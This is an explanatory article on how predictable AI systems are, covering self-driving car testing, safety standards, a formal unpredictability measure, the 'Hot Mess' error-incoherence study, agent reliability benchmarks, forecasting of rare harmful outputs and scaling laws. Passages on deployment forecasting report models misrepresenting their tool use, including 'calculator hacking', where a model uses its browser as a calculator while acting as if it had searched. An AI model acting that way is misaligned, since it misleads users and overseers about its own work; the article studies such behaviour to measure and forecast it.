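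Koopman warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that if the real world contains many different surprises, each very rare, developers of self-driving cars may never reach acceptable safety by driving until something fails, fixing it and driving on. Suppose one city has ten kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 1,000 km on average, and another has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 10 million km. A test car drives a million km in each city, and engineers fix each kind of surprise the first time they see it. They will almost certainly fix all ten kinds in the first city, but only about 10% of the kinds in the second, where surprises will remain almost as frequent as before.

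| | City with 10 kinds | City with 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises at the start | One per 100 km | One per 100 km |
| Kinds seen in a million km | All 10 | About 9,500 |
| Surprises afterwards | Practically none | One per 110 km |
| Distance needed to halve the rate | About 700 km | About 7 million km |

If surprises arrive at random, the chance that a given kind has not appeared after a certain distance is e⁻ˣ, where *x* is the average number of times it would appear over that distance. In the city with ten kinds, *x* is 1,000 and the chance is practically zero. In the other city, *x* is 0.1, so about 90.5% of the kinds have not appeared, and the engineers' roughly 9,500 repairs have reduced the rate of surprises by only 9.5%.

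Yet the rate of surprises in that city is easy to forecast, even though nobody can say what the next one will be. Engineers can also find out early which sort of city they are in by recording surprises for a while before fixing any. After 10,000 km, each car will have met about 100 surprises. In the city with ten kinds of surprise, each kind will have occurred about ten times, while in the other city nearly every surprise will be of a new kind.

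The calculation assumes that each repair works and affects only one kind of surprise. Training a car on one odd situation may also help it with similar ones, which would make testing more effective, but the training may also fail. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses.

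There could be 100,000 kinds of surprise because ordinary things can combine in so many ways. Twenty features of a street scene, each present or absent, give more than a million combinations. Koopman's example is a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent set of training data includes people, poles and stop signs, but it may not include this combination.

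Koopman uses "edge case" for anything that was missing or under-represented in a car's training data, however common people think it is. Someone wearing shorts in winter could be an edge case even if every pedestrian has seen this before. This is another narrow definition, in which surprise depends on the training data rather than on what people expected.

Koopman thinks companies have in practice given up on training their cars for every edge case, and notes that they now employ remote assistants to help when a car's system is uncertain. For this to work, the car has to request help when it needs it, and the assistant has to understand the scene, have enough time and control to deal with it, and make the right decision. The first step is a serious technical problem, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in exactly the situations for which they lack training.

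### Guidance written for AI

ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), uses a much broader notion of predictability than ISO 21448. It treats predictability as one aspect of trustworthiness and lists it separately from reliability. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* paraphrases its definition of predictability as a property that "enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the outcome". The definition does not require the outcome to be good. A car that never detects pedestrians at night is predictable under ISO/IEC 22989 to anyone who knows about the defect, though the defect would be a known hazard under ISO 21448. If a car always parks safely but chooses its space erratically, it is unpredictable under ISO/IEC 22989, but this is of little relevance to ISO 21448. The definition also does not specify which stakeholders must be able to make reliable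 assumptions.

Newer industry-specific guidance is closer to ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 for AI in road vehicles, covers unwanted vehicle behaviour that comes from an AI component, whether the component has a fault or works as built but gives an inadequate output.

In aviation, engineers traditionally trace each piece of software back to a written requirement, so that any code without a requirement stands out. They cannot do this with the weights of a trained model. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data, and that developers cannot separate the behaviour from the data and the learning process. The agency published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a new draft of its technical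 guidance in June 2026.

EASA advises aviation authorities to ask applicants where the system is meant to operate and what it should not be used for. Authorities should also ask whether the test evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases, and how the operator will detect and manage unexpected behaviour after deployment. The last question implies that some unexpected behaviour will get through approval. EASA is also willing to rely on checking instead of prediction. An AI tool may not need formal qualification, however erratic it is, if people independently verify everything it produces.

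### Systems with no fixed task

ISO 21448 fits a general-purpose language model badly from its first step. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that such a model has no single task, so there is no specification to verify it against. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, add that people can adapt the model to purposes its designers never considered, from medical diagnosis to writing malware, and each purpose brings its own hazards. A full list of triggering conditions would have to cover anything a user might type. ISO 21448 has a milder version of this problem with driving, because it applies to automation levels 1 to 5, and level 5, full automation, has an unlimited operating domain.

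Chatbots have no good equivalent of road testing. A rate of harmful answers per million conversations combines low-risk requests, such as those for rhymes, with high-risk ones, such as questions about overdoses, so it may change whenever people find a new use for the system.

Leveson's method transfers better, because an analyst can start from what the system can do. If an AI agent can only read a calendar and send emails, the analyst can ask when sending an email would cause harm and does not need to list every possible email. The method is less helpful for an agent that writes and runs its own code, because it can create new kinds of action.

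Engineers can reply that nobody needs to show that a general-purpose model is safe for everything. Even if the clinic's vendor built its program on such a model, it can restrict the program to drafting notes from recordings of consultations with adults, which makes a list of scenarios feasible again. But something has to enforce the restriction. Koopman and Widen point out that older safety standards often left this to a human operator, such as a pilot who decides not to fly in a storm. A system without an operator has to detect when it is outside its limits, and respond safely if events force it outside them without warning. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* suggests a finer restriction, a "safety envelope" that rejects individual cases in which the estimated probability of harm is too high.

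Zanotti and colleagues apply an idea from disaster planning to unknown hazards in AI. Nobody can prevent a volcanic eruption, but a government can stop people from building near the volcano. Developers can likewise reduce exposure to hazards they haven't identified, by keeping a model out of critical work, releasing it to a limited number of users at first, and monitoring what happens. They admit that a small trial may miss risks that appear only when many people use a system.

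Suppose a chatbot gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10 million conversations. A trial of 100,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of revealing it. A public service that handles 50 million conversations a day will produce it about five times a day. Monitoring could catch it on the first day if somebody recognised the answer as dangerous, but at least one user would already have received it.

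## The error left to the best available predictor

Researchers who study how to forecast AI behaviour define unpredictability narrowly, as the extent to which the best available predictor still gets a system's results wrong. They ask how well anyone could have predicted an outcome with the means available, whereas safety engineers ask whether their analysis listed a harmful outcome.

### The definition symbol by symbol

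*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* expresses this idea as a formula. In a simple version, the unpredictability *Q* is:

*Q* = min over *p̂* in *F*(*b*) of E[ *S*( *p̂*(*V* | *i*, *s*, *u*), *v* ) ]

This error is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in a stated family would receive for its forecasts. The table shows what each symbol means for the clinic's note-taking program.

| Symbol | Meaning | At the clinic |
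|---|---|---|
| *i* | One task | The recording of one consultation |
| *s* and *u* | The system and its user | The program and the doctor |
| *V* | Validity, a measure of how good the result is | Whether the note is complete and correct |
| *v* | The value that *V* turns out to have | 1 if it is, 0 if it is not |
| *p̂* | A predictor, which gives a probability for each value of *V* | A nurse who gives the note a 95% chance of being right |
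| *F*(*b*) | A family of predictors with a limited budget *b* | Nurses with two minutes per recording |
| *S* | The penalty for a forecast, given the result | The squared gap used in the Brier score |
| E | The average over the tasks, systems and users that actually occur | A year of consultations |

A fuller version of the formula also gives the predictor the history of earlier tasks and results and specifies how far ahead it must predict.

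*Q* depends heavily on the family and the budget. If the family contains every possible computer program and the system involves no chance, *Q* is zero, because one of those programs always forecasts correctly. Finding that program may take far more computing than anyone has, so a smaller family gives a more useful value of *Q*.

When an outcome depends on chance, even the best predictor has some expected error. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7. The best forecast is 0.7, which leaves a squared error of 0.09 after heads and 0.49 after tails. The expected Brier score is therefore 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and neither more data nor a faster computer can lower it.

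Researchers can rarely try every predictor in a family, so a measured score is only an upper bound on *Q*. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives an example from a competition in which AI agents had to find rewards in a simulated arena. Always predicting the most common outcome gave a Brier score of 0.453. Using the average success rate of all the agents lowered the score to 0.248, and using each agent's own rate lowered it to 0.176. A predictor that also used the details of each task, such as the distance to the reward, scored 0.148. The agents' results were the same throughout, but someone who stopped at the overall average would have thought them almost as unpredictable as a fair coin, which scores 0.25.

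### Why the target is validity

Under this definition, the predictor forecasts the validity of an output, which can be any measurable sign of a good result, such as accuracy, safety or response time. The target is not the exact output because people often use AI for work they could not easily do themselves. A nurse who could predict every word of a note, for example, would hardly need the program to write it.

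Validity can be much harder to predict than the output. If a program labels every photograph of a mole "harmless", anyone can predict its output, but predicting which labels will be wrong requires diagnosing the moles.

A drawback of this target is that someone must decide in advance what to measure. If the clinic checks only whether notes are complete and correct, *Q* might not rise when the program starts recording relatives' private conversations, even though the broad definition would count that surprise.

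A low *Q* also doesn't make a system good by itself, since a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* sets the goal of systems that are both valid and predictable, and illustrates the difference between the two properties with six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F, each with an average validity of 62.5%. Car A's results depend on how winding the road is, and car B's on how foggy it is. Predicting the results of cars C and D requires knowing both. No simple formula based on fog and bends works well for cars E and F.

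Suppose car A completes 95% of its trips on gentle roads and 30% on winding ones, and makes the same number of trips on each. Its overall completion rate is 62.5%. A predictor that uses only this overall rate has a Brier score of 0.234, while one that uses the rate for each type of road has a score of 0.129.

The *validity envelope* is the largest set of conditions in which the expected validity is at least a chosen level ω and the predictor's loss is at most a chosen level σ. If ω is 0.9 and σ is 0.05, car A's gentle roads qualify, because 95% of those trips succeed and their Brier score is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The owner can keep car A to such roads, but the owner of car F has no obvious boundary to stay within. Both limits apply to averages, so an envelope could include a few very dangerous trips among many safe ones.

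A predictor can enforce such a boundary by rejecting tasks. In one experiment, researchers used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to put data into a standard format. A small separate program estimated the chance of success for each task before GPT-3 attempted it. Rejecting the tasks with an estimate below 1% avoided 46% of the errors and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. The success rate was 69.2% on the remaining tasks, up from 55.2% on all tasks.

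### Two models that are wrong equally often

An average error rate does not show how predictable the errors are. Suppose two models each get 40% of their answers to a set of yes-or-no questions wrong. The consistent model gets the same 40% of the questions wrong every time. The erratic model has a 40% chance of getting each question wrong on any run. The table gives the best Brier score a predictor can expect.

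| What the predictor knows | Consistent model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the average failure rate | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| How often the model fails each question | 0 | 0.24 |

Someone who knows only the average accuracy should give every answer a 0.6 chance of being right. The squared error is then 0.16 for a right answer and 0.36 for a wrong one, which averages 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Someone with a list of the questions the consistent model fails can forecast each of its results with certainty. No such list exists for the erratic model, so further testing cannot improve the forecast.

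Repeated runs help only with the erratic model. A majority vote over 25 of its independent runs would give the right answer about 85% of the time, while the consistent model would make the same mistakes in every run.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of several models' error came from run-to-run variation. Their study, which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, asks whether advanced AI systems are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They used a standard statistical formula to separate the two:

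error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the variance divided by the total error. This fraction is 0 if the model makes the same errors on every run, and 1 if all of its error comes from variation between runs.

When a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, a model that fails a question with probability *q* has an average score of 1 − *q*. Its squared bias is *q*², its variance is *q*(1 − *q*), and its error is their sum, *q*. The erratic model has a squared bias of 0.16, a variance of 0.24 and an error of 0.4, so its error-incoherence is 0.24/0.4 = 0.6. The consistent model has no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.

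The erratic model's variance of 0.24 equals its Brier score in the table because both measure the error left to a predictor who knows how often the model fails each question. Error-incoherence is the variance's share of the total error, so it can be high even when the variance is low. If a model fails each question in one run out of a hundred, a predictor who knows this gets a Brier score of only 0.0099, but the model's error-incoherence is 0.99.

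Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the Chinese model Qwen3, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how a model would act in situations such as being disconnected. The models generally attempted each question at least 30 times. For the science and general-knowledge questions, the researchers also changed the worked examples in the prompt from run to run, so part of the variance there comes from the prompts. Their main results use Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the distance between probabilities, instead of squared error, but squared error gave similar results.

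Their clearest finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. Since harder questions tend to need more reasoning, the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had much higher error-incoherence.

The results on model size are mixed. When Qwen3 models answered general-knowledge questions, the larger ones had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of their remaining error.

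Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts. This is useful for exam questions, but it can't help after an agent has taken an action it can't undo, such as deleting a file.

### The argument over the "hot mess" results

Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody intended. The blogger RobertM disputed this in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. One objection is to the word "incoherence", which the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* used without the prefix "error-". A model that almost never fails would count as highly incoherent if its variance were tiny and its bias even tinier, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as coherent. This objection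 is sound, because error-incoherence describes the make-up of a model's errors, not how many it makes.

RobertM also argued that in most of the experiments error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew, and that none of them justified conclusions about superintelligent systems. A member of the research team replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, apologised for sloppy passages in the accompanying blog post and revised it, but defended the paper. Sohl-Dickstein argued that companies are working hard to reduce their models' total error but not trying to change how it divides into bias and variance. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues describe an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error-incoherence, and call the result on length the most robust.

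*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* criticizes the result on length. It suggests that a short argument may be able to support only a few of the possible answers to a question, while a long one could support more. The answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question does not rule this out. The correlation is still useful to a forecaster, who can expect errors to be less repeatable on long tasks without knowing why.

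The cause of the errors matters more to someone who wants to fix them. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that an agent may lose track of something it learned early on, fail to look for information it needs, or have all the information and still choose badly. The post proposes repeating the relevant information just before the decision to see which failures disappear, but reports no such test.

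### Why answers vary even at zero temperature

Much of the variation between runs comes from random sampling, which operators control with a setting called temperature. At zero temperature, the software always picks the most probable next piece of text, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer, but sometimes the answers still differ.

The reason is that a computer rounds as it adds the many numbers used to calculate a model's probabilities, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds up to 101.

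Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, mention two things that can change the calculation from one run to the next. The first is the number of users' requests the server processes together, which depends on how busy it is. The second is the order in which the processor carries out parts of the calculation, which may vary each time. The resulting differences are usually too small to matter. But when two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is more probable, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

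A user who cannot see the server's other traffic has to treat this variation as random. An engineer can remove it by making the software add the numbers in the same order every time, which usually makes it slower.

### Measuring agents over repeated runs

Rabanser and colleagues also measured how much agents vary in practice. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks: GAIA, which has 165 tasks that involve web browsing and file handling, and τ-bench, a customer service simulation from which they used 26 airline tasks. Each agent attempted each task five times. They set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models did not offer that setting, so some of those models' variation may come from sampling.

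The twelve proposed metrics fall into four groups. Consistency covers whether an agent gets the same outcome, takes similar actions and uses similar resources each time. Robustness covers how it handles faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Predictability covers its confidence in its own work. Safety covers how often and how badly it breaks rules.

To measure the consistency of outcomes, they take the share *p* of successful runs for each task, calculate (2*p* − 1)², and average this over all tasks. The consistent model from the earlier example would score 1, because its *p* is 0 or 1 on every task. The erratic model succeeds 60% of the time, so its true score is (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. With only five runs per task, however, chance agreement would raise its average score to about 0.23, so the metric somewhat overstates the consistency of erratic agents.

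Even so, outcome consistency was low across the models. Agents tended to choose similar types of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways. Overall reliability, which combines the first three groups of metrics, improved only a little over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do, and the researchers tried only one set of supporting software for each.

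Rabanser and colleagues define predictability more narrowly than *Q*, because their predictor is always the agent, which rates its confidence after finishing a task. They found that recent models were better calibrated, meaning they succeeded about 80% of the time when they reported 80% confidence. But on GAIA, the models' confidence ratings did not become noticeably better at separating successes from failures. Calibration alone can be of little use. An agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks and reports 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the user decide which results to check.

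*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends the four groups to six by adding whether an agent can recover from errors and whether people can govern it. It also tests how often *all* of an agent's repeated attempts succeed without damaging side effects. The consistent model would pass 60% of tasks on this test, however many attempts it made. The erratic model would pass only about 8% (0.6⁵) with five attempts per task.

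How much this matters depends on whether anyone checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, but unacceptable if it works alone.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

The Brier score barely distinguishes good forecasts of rare failures from bad ones. Suppose a failure occurs in 35 of every 100,000 conversations. A forecaster who expects 35 and one who expects 2 will have average scores that differ by only about one ten-millionth. Researchers who forecast such failures therefore often use the ratio between the predicted and actual rates.

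A small test may also contain no failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) deal with this by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a failure. For example, a model may refuse a request for instructions to make a poisonous gas on almost every run but give a dangerous answer once in 10,000. Much of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so the researchers studied how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts.

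The highest elicitation probability among a set of prompts tends to rise in a regular pattern as the set grows. Suppose the riskiest prompt in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in a thousand has one of 10⁻⁴. If the exponent shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten riskiest prompts in a test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. They assume that −log(−log *p*) rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts.

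They tried the method on Anthropic models from 2024, with prompts that asked about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their forecasts of the riskiest prompt, 34% were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses the same advice worded differently. In a smaller test that counted a wider range of harmful answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest prompt would succeed in more than half of its runs.

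The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, and the test prompts came from the same source as the later ones. In real use, attackers may change their prompts when the old ones fail.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared forecasts of model misbehaviour with what happened after release. They work at OpenAI and had access to ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. They cut off conversations with an existing model after one of the user's messages and had a newer model write the next reply. An automated grader counted each kind of misbehaviour in these replies, and the rate became the forecast. After the newer model was released, the same grader measured the rate in its real conversations.

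The 60 comparisons covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour in three models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91. However, some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. But for the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer than the no-change forecast in eight.

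The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated software and the real service. Without them, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. Much of the apparent unpredictability therefore came from a fault in the test that engineers could correct. But a simulation, like any small trial, can still miss a very rare catastrophe.

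Outside auditors have less information, so the same model is harder for them to predict. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts for three recent OpenAI models were wrong by a factor of roughly three on average. Williams and colleagues compared the two sources directly and found an average error of 2.44 times with WildChat and 1.75 times with recent private data. Across the five models that Sheahan and Carroll examined, errors in the WildChat forecasts were about 37 times as large for agent-related misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use, as for other categories. This is probably because people in 2023 mostly used chatbots for short conversations.

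## Prediction for new situations and new models

Sheahan and Carroll's forecasts were worst for agent-related misbehaviour, which the old chat logs hardly contained. Some researchers focus on this difficulty and study what can be predicted about behaviour nobody has observed yet, whether from a familiar system in a new environment or from a model that developers have not trained yet.

### Ruling out decisions in a new environment

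In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an AI system whose operators have watched it in one environment and want to use it in another. The researchers assume that the system chooses as if it consulted a *world model*, an internal account of what causes what. An observer can see the system's inputs, its decisions and their outcomes, but not the world model, and many different world models may fit the same observations.

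The observer can rule out a decision if some other decision would be better under every world model that fits. Bellot and colleagues call a system *weakly predictable* in the new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. The two definitions are equivalent for a system with two options. If a weakly predictable system has ten options, the observer may be able to rule out only one of them, but that may be enough if it is the dangerous one.

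### A medical example

Bellot and colleagues imagine an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease. Whether a treatment works depends on the patient's blood pressure, which is at one of two levels. The AI has learned exactly how well each treatment works for its current patients. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one of these levels, the target level.

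The patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart in advance. The table shows which treatments work for each type without the drug, and what two possible world models imply about patients who take the drug.

| Patient type | Blood pressure without the drug | What works without the drug | What works with it, under world model 1 | What works with it, under world model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
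| 1 | Target level | B | B | B |
| 2 | Other level | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Other level | A | B | A |
| 4 | Target level | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Other level | Neither | B | A |

Without the drug, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI prefers B. If the AI has world model 1, it expects A to work with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8 in patients who take the drug, so it will stay with B. If it has world model 2, it expects A to work with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.4, so it will switch to A. Because the two world models give the same probabilities for everything that has happened so far, even an endless record of past treatments would not show the observer which one the AI has.

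The difficulty comes from types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure the drug changes. The observer knows how the treatments work for people who are at the target level without the drug, but those people may differ from the others in other ways. If they are fitter, for example, a treatment that works for them may not work for someone who reaches the target level only because of the drug.

### When the observer can rule a decision out

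Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision by an AI after a change that fixes a variable at a known value. The test compares the worst case for one decision, B, with the best case for another, A. Both cases assume that the decision works as well as observed for patients who were already at that value. For everyone else, the worst case assumes that B fails, and the best case assumes that A succeeds. If B's worst case is better than A's best case, the AI will not choose A. If no pair of decisions passes this test, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

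In the example, B's worst case is 0.4, because B works for types 1 and 4. A's best case is 0.8, made up of 0.2 for type 4 and 0.6 for the three types that the drug affects. The observer therefore cannot rule out A. The observer cannot rule out B either, since A's worst case is 0.2 and B's best case is 1. The AI might expect B to do better than A by up to 0.8 or worse by up to 0.4.

The result depends heavily on how common the new conditions were in the old environment. Suppose 90% of patients had been at the target level, and B had worked for 80% of them and A for 60%. B's lowest possible success rate would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and A's highest would be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.64, so the observer could predict that the AI would choose B. If only 40% had been at the target level, the same success rates would give 0.32 and 0.84, and the observer could not predict the AI's choice. Watching the AI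 in more environments can also help, because fewer world models will fit everything it has done.

### When nobody knows exactly what will change

People who move a system to a new setting often know much less than the hospital in the example, which knows exactly what the drug does. They may know only that the patients will be different. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns that something about a variable will change, but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, no matter what the record contains.

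Partial knowledge narrows the possibilities somewhat. Suppose the hospital wants to use the AI for older patients and knows that 90% of them are at the target level, instead of 40%, but does not know why. For patients at that level, the AI's estimate of how much better B does than A could be anywhere from −0.55 to 1, compared with −1 to 1 without any information. The bounds in this case are not the tightest possible, so the AI may be more predictable than they suggest.

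These results are about what an observer can prove, but an observer may still be able to make a good guess without proof. The definition treats all world models that fit the data equally, however strange they are. A pharmacologist might consider world model 2 absurd and correctly predict that the AI will stay with B. The error *Q* left to the best available predictor could therefore be small even for a system that is not weakly predictable. Bellot and colleagues allow for some expert knowledge of this kind. If the observer can assume that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery once some other measured variable is taken into account, the range narrows.

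### What the theorems assume

The theorems assume that the AI chooses whatever is best according to its world model, and that the observer's data include the payoff the AI is pursuing. They also assume the AI is competent, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer watched it. The AI must have tried every decision there at least occasionally, or the observer would have no results to compare.

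Bellot and colleagues also work out what happens when some of these assumptions hold only roughly. In the medical example, B's expected advantage over A lies between −0.4 and 0.8 when the assumptions hold exactly. If the AI's probabilities may differ slightly from the true ones, the range widens to between −0.55 and 0.88. If the AI instead pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the hospital's measure at least 90% of the time when that measure shows a healthy patient, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. An observer who knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the hospital's measure can conclude nothing about what the AI will do.

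Current language models probably do not meet these assumptions. Hägele and colleagues found that models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed world model and a fixed goal. This is a bigger problem for the reassuring results than for the discouraging ones, because relaxing an assumption about the AI only adds to the ways it might behave. If an observer cannot rule out A for a perfectly rational AI, they also cannot rule it out for an AI that might be irrational. But a proof that a rational AI will avoid A may not hold for an irrational one.

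The theorems also assume that the observer sees only the AI's behaviour. Someone who could read the world model from the AI's weights could tell the two versions in the table apart, and Bellot and colleagues think their results strengthen the case for designing or inferring world models. A developer who could build a realistic copy of the new environment could also run the AI there and watch. The limits therefore don't apply to every possible predictor.

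Some questions cannot be answered from an AI's behaviour, even in the familiar environment. Bellot and colleagues ask whether an observer can tell if a decision is fair according to an AI's world model, meaning that the model gives the same expected result for a patient as it would if that patient belonged to another group. Any record of behaviour is compatible with both a world model in which the decision is perfectly fair and one in which it is very unfair.

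### Forecasting the loss of a model before training it

A model that hasn't been trained yet has no track record, so forecasters extrapolate from smaller or older models. They have been most successful at predicting the loss in *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to calculate this loss. Researchers give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.05 gives 3.0. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these values over every piece of text in the test. A lower loss means better predictions, but Raschka points out that it does not measure success at tasks.

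From about 2020, researchers found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use larger models and more data. Such a curve is called a scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this one:

loss = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of pieces of text in the training data. A model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion pieces of text has a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Multiplying both numbers by ten takes about a hundred times as much computing and lowers the predicted loss to 1.81. The 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. It reflects aleatoric uncertainty in the text, since even a perfect predictor could not be sure of the next word.

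Forecasts of this kind have worked over large differences in scale. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasting GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

A forecast of a model's loss may not show what the model will be able to do. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued that developers can predict a model's overall loss but not its specific abilities. One of their examples was three-digit addition by GPT-3, a 2020 model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of the sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Current models do these sums easily,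 but the example shaped later debate.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and added that nobody could have predicted it simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. (Emergent misalignment is a different phenomenon, which results from fine-tuning and not from size.)

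The claim about prediction does not follow from the claim about size. A child who is too short to reach a shelf may reach it in two years, and a doctor with a growth chart can forecast roughly when. Someone who records only whether the child can reach the shelf will see no progress until the child reaches it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made a similar argument about language models in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods, both of which give no credit for nearly right answers. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, its performance improved smoothly with model size.

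The effect is easy to reproduce with a task that requires ten steps, where a model has the same independent chance of getting each step right.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A forecaster who looks only at the right-hand column may conclude that the ability appeared suddenly, although the values in the left-hand column were rising all along. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 support this view. The company predicted GPT-4's results on a selection of programming problems from models that used at most a thousandth of the computing. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate, which changes much more smoothly than the success rate itself.

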